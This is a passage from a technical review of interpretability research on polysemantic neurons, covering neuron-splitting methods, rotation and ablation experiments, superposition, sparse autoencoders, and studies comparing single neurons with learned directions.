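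Bağcı and colleagues also split neurons in two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. They divided one Gemma neuron, which an AI model had described as responding to text about software development, into 24 subunits, including ones for font styles, the Middle East and dates in system logs. Descriptions of subunits predicted activity on new text better than descriptions of whole neurons (75.9 against 62.1 in one Gemma layer), though several sparse autoencoders scored higher than both. In another test, an AI judge saw five passages, four of which activated the unit, and had to pick the one that didn't. It succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time for DUNE's subunits and 20.3 per cent for the original neurons, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The rate for subunits rose to 38.3 per cent when the test used only activating passages above 75 per cent of a subunit's maximum, which suggests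 that the subunits' weaker responses remain mixed.

### Clusters, inputs and top images

All four methods need a number of clusters, and none of them can determine it from the neuron alone. PURE normally uses two, and it fails to separate neurons that seem to have three meanings. O'Mahony and colleagues choose a distance threshold instead. One of their neurons responds to underwater scenes. Thresholds between about 14 and 17 split it into two concepts, scuba divers and everything else, while thresholds above 17 give only one. Either result is reasonable because there is no settled way to decide where one concept ends.

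HDBSCAN doesn't fully solve the problem, because its result depends on a chosen minimum group size and on how many activations it receives. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted both settings to control the number of subunits, so that they could compare DUNE with autoencoders of the same size. The 60,000 strongest positions per neuron gave about four subunits on average, and 400,000 gave about eight. Coherence was similar, at 62.7 and 64.9. At the lower setting, the algorithm split 673 of the 768 neurons, but this isn't a measure of how many neurons are mixed.

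Clustering can work without the assumption that meanings use separate inputs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, which contribute 3 and 1 on dogs and 1 and 3 on cars. These patterns are different enough that PURE could sort the pictures correctly, but both inputs contribute to both meanings. If the dog subunit takes the first input and the car subunit takes the second, a quarter of the signal from every dog still goes to the car subunit.

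Such overlap may be common. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate functions in vision models, language models and networks trained on several tasks. They found that they could often separate functions that shared the same neurons as different combinations of those neurons. In vision models, for example, they could selectively remove content or style, although overlapping sets of neurons carried both. A method that assigns whole inputs to subunits can't use this kind of separation.

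The inputs can be mixed too. If the fur neuron also responds to carpets, so will the dog subunit. All the methods that use contributions look back only one layer. Dreyer and colleagues leave clustering over the full path through the network to future work.

The reliance on top images is the easiest of the three to test. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, clustered contributions in GPT2-small, a language model. For each neuron, he kept the first text examples he found, up to 100, that reached at least 75 per cent of its maximum activation, so that weaker responses would be included. Clustering by contributions gave tighter groups than clustering by the inputs alone, with an average distance within groups of 0.21 compared with 0.31. In one neuron, examples of the main meaning outnumbered those of a second by almost 50 to 1, so anyone who read a dozen examples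 would probably have concluded that the neuron had one meaning. A meaning that rare would appear about twice among 100 pictures, and the method of O'Mahony and colleagues would probably discard it, because it drops groups of fewer than five.

DUNE is less exposed to this problem. Its 400,000 positions are about a sixth of those the researchers sampled from ImageNet, so they include many moderate activations, and a meaning needs only 1,000 positions to form a group. Hesse and colleagues avoid top images by averaging over every training image of a class, but their method finds only meanings that differ between classes.

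### Whether the split changes the computation

DUNE leaves the network's answers unchanged, which the DUNE paper counts as perfect faithfulness. This doesn't show that the split is correct, because any division of the weights, including the random one in the table, adds up to the original neuron. Evidence for a particular division has to come from what its subunits respond to.

Unless someone intervenes, the split changes only the description of the neuron. Later layers receive the same sum as before, and the dog and car subunits share the same outgoing weight. A researcher can now tell whether the dog or car inputs activated the neuron. But if the weight leads to a neuron for cats and lorries, dogs still count towards lorries as much as cars do.

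The subunits aren't independent either if a ReLU follows the sum. If the dog subunit has a value of 4.5 and the car subunit has a value of −5, the neuron outputs zero, so it doesn't pass the strong response to the dog to the next layer.

Bağcı and colleagues tested whether subunits work better than whole neurons for editing the output of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures. They asked the model whether an object such as a cake was present, found the subunits that pushed it towards answering "yes", and set them to zero while it wrote a caption. This removed the object from 69 per cent of the captions and kept 56 per cent of the other objects. Setting the original neurons to zero removed the object from only 19 per cent of captions and kept 78 per cent of the other objects. Pushing those neurons below zero raised removal to 55 per cent but kept only 41 per cent of the other objects.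 Editing subunits therefore worked better than editing whole neurons, but it still lost nearly half of the other objects, so it falls well short of removing a single concept.

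## Whether the individual neuron is the right unit

DUNE divides neurons into parts, but it still starts from the neurons that training produced. Oikarinen and colleagues define a unit of explanation more broadly, as any single number that depends on the network's input, such as one neuron's activation or a weighted sum of many. Researchers call such a sum a direction, because its weights define a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. A layer of 256 neurons has infinitely many directions, so one region per neuron makes sense as a goal only if there is some reason to prefer the 256 that correspond to single neurons.

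### Rotating a layer's axes

Suppose one neuron responds only to dogs and another only to cars, so a dog gives the activations (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the neurons with two weighted sums of their activations. The dog then gives (0.71, −0.71) and the car gives (0.71, 0.71), so the first sum responds equally to both. No information is lost, because the next layer can apply the opposite rotation and recover the original values.

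Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scene photographs, then scored the 256 new directions with Network Dissection. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if all directions were equally easy to interpret. With partial rotations, the number declined gradually as the rotation grew. Ten repeats on each of two other AlexNets also showed a drop, which was larger for the network trained on scenes than for the one trained on ImageNet.

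The rotation barely reduced accuracy. The researchers kept the early layers of a scene network fixed and retrained the later ones from scratch, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent before retraining, and rose to 51.9 per cent without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it.

This is good evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, which earlier research had disputed. One of the researchers' examples suggests how the difference could go unnoticed. A rotated direction for heads looked consistent on its most activating pictures, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best neuron's. However, random directions are a weak baseline, because a random rotation blends nearly all 256 neurons into every new direction. A well-chosen sum of three or four neurons might be easier to interpret than any single neuron.

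Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give a reason neurons might be special. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the values before ReLU can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the 45-degree rotation comes first, the values become (0, −1.41), ReLU turns both into zero, and no later layer can recover the signal. Godfrey and colleagues prove that a later layer can undo a change made before ReLU only if the change reorders the neurons or multiplies them by positive numbers. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the layer's output.

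If neurons are special because of ReLU, they should lose their advantage where there is no ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on a ResNet-50, a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The last two have no activation function on the output of their residual blocks, and there the rotation didn't lower the share of interpretable units. The case for neurons is therefore weaker for any layer whose output is added directly to other outputs, as in most transformers.

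Godfrey and colleagues also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. When they could only reorder and rescale the neurons at the join, the combined network's accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent at most layers. It fell even less when they could mix the neurons freely. Neurons in separately trained networks therefore correspond to a large extent, but some of what the networks have in common lies in combinations of neurons.

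### Switching neurons off

The rotation test shows what neurons respond to, but not whether the network relies on them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this on a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They set each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time and without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. They used training pictures to rank the neurons, and separate pictures to measure the effect of removing groups of them.

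The four neurons that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last column is the ordinary accuracy of choosing among all 365 scenes, where guessing gives 0.27 per cent. Results for the other scenes were similar. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important neurons left 53.0 per cent accuracy on that scene, while removing the other 492 instead lowered that accuracy by only 3.6 points.

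The damage was concentrated on ski resorts but also affected other scenes. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and if every scene has equally many test pictures, misclassifying every ski resort picture would account for at most 0.27 points of that.

Bau and colleagues also edited a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 neurons for trees removed more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. Switching on 20 neurons for doors added doors where a door made sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky.

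These results show that small groups of neurons are useful units for intervening on the network. They are weaker evidence for single neurons, since the largest effects came from groups of 20. The researchers also chose the neurons for the classifier by the damage they caused, and a neuron with several meanings can cause damage as easily as one with a single meaning.

Other studies seem to contradict them. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, cite a 2018 finding by Morcos and colleagues that neurons selective for one class contribute little to how well a network generalises, and report that their own experiments agree. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes the Morcos finding as being about overall classification performance, which can hide a large loss in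 a single class. Removing 20 of the ski-resort neurons nearly destroyed the recognition of one scene, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

The studies also use "interpretable" for different properties. Chen and colleagues mean class selectivity, but in the scene network, neurons important to many scenes matched labelled concepts better than neurons important to one scene or none. A neuron for snow, for example, might be important to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos.

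### More features than neurons

The main argument against neurons is that a layer may have too few of them. The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons as overlapping directions. Here is a layer with two neurons that stores three features: dogs, cars and flowers. The next layer reads them with three sums, each followed by ReLU:

- dog = ReLU(*n*₁ − *n*₂)
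- car = ReLU(*n*₂ − *n*₁)
- flower = ReLU(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1)

| Picture | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | Dog reading | Car reading | Flower reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network correctly identifies any object that appears alone, but both neurons are mixed. The first responds to dogs and flowers, and the second responds to cars and flowers. In the last row, a dog beside a car produces the same activations as a flower, so the network can't distinguish them. If dogs and cars rarely appear together, this confusion does less harm than having no way to represent flowers. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present at the same time.

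A network with two neurons can't give each of three features its own neuron. It has to leave a feature out or let features share neurons, and the same holds for 10,000 features in 2,048 neurons. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite research on toy models in which the best use of limited space tends to give the most important features their own neurons and make the less important ones share. So a layer can contain both neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several, as the image networks in earlier sections do.

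Neurons can mix features even when there are enough neurons to go around, though *Unboxing the Black Box* presents mixing as a way to cope with a shortage. The rotated layer at the start of this section had two neurons for two features, and both sums were still mixed. Without a ReLU, there is no clear reason for training to favor the unrotated version. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks could become more monosemantic without performing worse, which also suggests that a shortage of neurons isn't the only cause of mixing.

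Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in full-sized networks. They trained several versions of AlexNet on the same scenes. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts with a detector, although the layer had the same number of neurons. They suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training. The number of neurons therefore can't explain all mixing, and some of it may be avoidable without any drawback.

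### Learned directions and sparse autoencoders

In the three-feature example, the readings are clean even though the neurons are not, so researchers who accept the superposition account look for the directions and interpret those rather than individual neurons.

Sparse autoencoders look for many directions at once. Let *z* be the list of a layer's activations for one input. The first half of the autoencoder calculates the strengths of a set of new units, usually many more than there are neurons:

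*c* = ReLU(*Wz* + *b*).

The second half rebuilds the activations from these strengths, *z* ≈ Σ *c*ⱼ*f*ⱼ, where each *f*ⱼ is a direction. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations while keeping most strengths at zero.

For the two-neuron layer, an autoencoder with three units could learn the directions for dogs, cars and flowers. It could rebuild the activations (1, 1) with the flower unit alone or with the dog and car units together. Because training favours using few active units, it would tend to use the flower unit, which is right for most pictures but wrong for a dog beside a car. No method that uses only this layer can distinguish the two cases, since their activations are identical.

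*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several problems with the units that sparse autoencoders learn. Some units never become active, and several can duplicate one another. One concept can split across narrower units, or a specific unit can absorb cases that a general one should cover. Retraining from a different random start can also produce different units. This last problem matters most for the choice between neurons and directions, because a finished network has one set of neurons but many possible dictionaries of directions.

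Tests on image networks in 2026 by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues and by Bağcı and colleagues showed two more shortcomings. Some units still mixed unrelated things, and the rebuilt activations lost part of the original signal. Even so, the units Bağcı and colleagues tested were closer to single concepts than the neurons were.

Some methods distinguish between reading a concept and changing it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn a pair of directions for each concept. Suppose a boat adds 1 to the activations of two neurons, while glare on the water adds only to the second. The first neuron alone, which is the direction (1, 0), then detects boats perfectly because glare doesn't affect it. But removing the boat requires lowering both neurons, along the direction (1, 1).

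A neuron can respond to a single region and still carry only part of the network's information about it. Switching off a neuron whose response closely overlaps with labelled boats may therefore have little effect on the network's answer.

On synthetic data, each of Doumanoglou and colleagues' learned detectors matched one concept with an IoU of 1 and the others with an IoU of 0. But the data had only three concepts in eight dimensions, so the concepts didn't have to share dimensions, and the test doesn't show that the method can undo superposition. For real image networks, they report that their directions often score substantially better for interpretability than those from two older methods, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation. Those comparisons don't include individual neurons, so they don't show whether any of these directions is better than the neurons.

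### Comparing neurons with directions

The most direct evidence about people comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. They paired each of 80 neurons, from 43 layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a learned direction. For each neuron, they collected the 300 pictures that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's activity on those pictures with ten directions. They kept the direction that was strongest on the most pictures.

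Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that barely did. They then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the strong group, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Each participant saw pictures for only neurons or only directions. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks.

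| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Photographs only | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2. Weak and strong groups matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3. Photographs with synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Colin and colleagues designed the second experiment to block a shortcut. If all the weak pictures show monkeys and one of the two new pictures is a monkey, a participant can reject it without knowing what the neuron responds to. They chose weak pictures with subjects similar to those of the strong ones, though this only partly worked. The gap between neurons and directions widened from 4.7 to 8.9 points, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Directions did significantly better than neurons in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers, where neurons for object parts are most common.

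The design of the comparison somewhat favours directions. Each direction came from the pictures that most strongly activated a single neuron, and the researchers kept only the most common of the ten directions. If a neuron responds to dogs and cars, the direction might represent only dogs, which are easier to recognise than the mixture. The result is good evidence that mixed neurons contain clearer components, but it doesn't show that the ten directions together explain the layer better than its neurons do. Most participants could also make sense of most neurons. Colin and colleagues call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, since people can group pictures correctly without being able to say what the pictures have in common.

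Removing a direction also lowered the network's score more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest group of layers. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the strongest of ten non-negative directions must account for at least a tenth of the activity they describe together, while one neuron among hundreds will usually account for much less. A fairer test would remove the same amount of activity in each case.

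Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with an automatic score, the average visual similarity of the five pictures that most activate a unit. They studied an early 256-neuron layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They clustered the layer's responses to pictures with *k*-means and used the centre of each cluster as a direction.

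These directions scored higher than both the neurons and a sparse autoencoder. Directions made from only the 128 lowest-scoring neurons were about as good as those made from the 128 highest-scoring ones, so the low-scoring neurons held about as much usable information. Adding two neurons together usually made them harder to interpret, but some pairs became clearer, especially when both neurons had low scores.

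Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between neurons and clusters in untrained networks. These networks have learned no features, so superposition can't explain that gap. At least part of the clusters' advantage must come from the pictures and the clustering, which groups pictures with similar activity. The study is also of limited use for judging object parts, because the score agreed well with human judgements only in early layers and the method averages each activation map over the whole picture, so it can't show where a direction responds.

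### Training can change the neurons

The networks that Colin and Klindt studied had no term in their loss that favoured single meanings. If a neuron responds to dogs and cars, and the next layer can tell the two apart, ordinary training doesn't reward separating them. These comparisons are a good reason to look for directions in such a network, but they provide little evidence about a network trained to have cleaner neurons, so they don't show that researchers should give up on single-region neurons.

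Some training losses, such as the Interpretable CNN's loss and MonoLoss, produce cleaner neurons by at least some measures. Neither guarantees a single region per neuron, but both show that training can change how much neurons mix concepts.

Superposition limits how far training can separate features. With two neurons and three features, no training method can give every feature its own neuron. The options are to drop a feature, let features share a neuron, or add a third neuron. Zhou and colleagues added neurons to a modified AlexNet, tripling its fifth layer from 256 to 768. Accuracy stayed within about half a point of the standard network's, and many more concepts had a detector, though some of the extra matches could be due to chance. Increasing the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons did not add a significant number of concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more,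 or that more would not help it recognise scenes.

The choice between neurons and directions therefore depends partly on whether the researcher can train the network. For a finished network, directions are usually the better option, although they require training and checking a second model. For a new network, single-region neurons would not need a second model, because they are already part of the calculation and their weights can be read directly. To test the goal, researchers could repeat Colin and colleagues' experiment, comparing neurons from a network trained for single regions with directions from an ordinary network of similar accuracy. This would be more useful than another comparison within ordinary networks.

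### Whether single meanings cost performance

If mixing lets a network store more features, removing it might make the network worse. Yan and colleagues attribute this view to a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which proposed that language models improve when training inhibits monosemanticity. Yan and colleagues say the idea came from comparing models of different sizes in the Pythia family.

That comparison used an indirect measure from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the product of a neuron's bias and the size of its input weights. In an idealised layer that packs *n* features into two dimensions, with only one present at a time, the product is

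cos(2π/*n*) / (cos(2π/*n*) − 1).

This gives 0.33 for three features, 0 for four and −1 for six, so a lower value suggests more sharing. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, which fits the view that larger models mix more. But the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one, and the two largest GPT-2 models are more monosemantic than the medium one. Yan and colleagues conclude that there is no clear relation with size, and add that the models also differ in their data and training.

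They propose the opposite view based on changes within a single model. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model which kind people prefer. In three GPT-2 models, the product rose in the earlier layers and fell in later ones. Llama has no bias terms, so they instead measured how much its activations differ between inputs, and this also rose. When they added a term to the loss that rewards such differences, the model learned the preferences better.

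Neither measure is a reliable guide to single neurons. The product counts a strongly negative bias as a sign of mixing, but in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks moderately negative biases were associated with single meanings. The Llama measure is based on the angle between two lists of activations, which doesn't change when the activations are rotated. The dog and the car are at right angles both as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and as (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), although the first neuron responds only to the dog in the first case and equally to both in the second. Yan and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that more varied activations help with learning preferences, but they don't show that monosemantic neurons help.

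The AlexNet results are more informative because Network Dissection scores the neurons themselves. Rotation removed 80 per cent of the detected concepts but barely changed accuracy, so a network can perform equally well with far fewer clean neurons. Among the versions trained differently, the one with batch normalisation had fewer detected concepts than the standard network but slightly higher accuracy (50.5 per cent against 50.0). The version without dropout, a technique that randomly silences neurons during training, had fewer object detectors and lower accuracy (49.2 per cent). Both differences in accuracy were under a percentage point, and they show no consistent relationship between clean neurons and performance.
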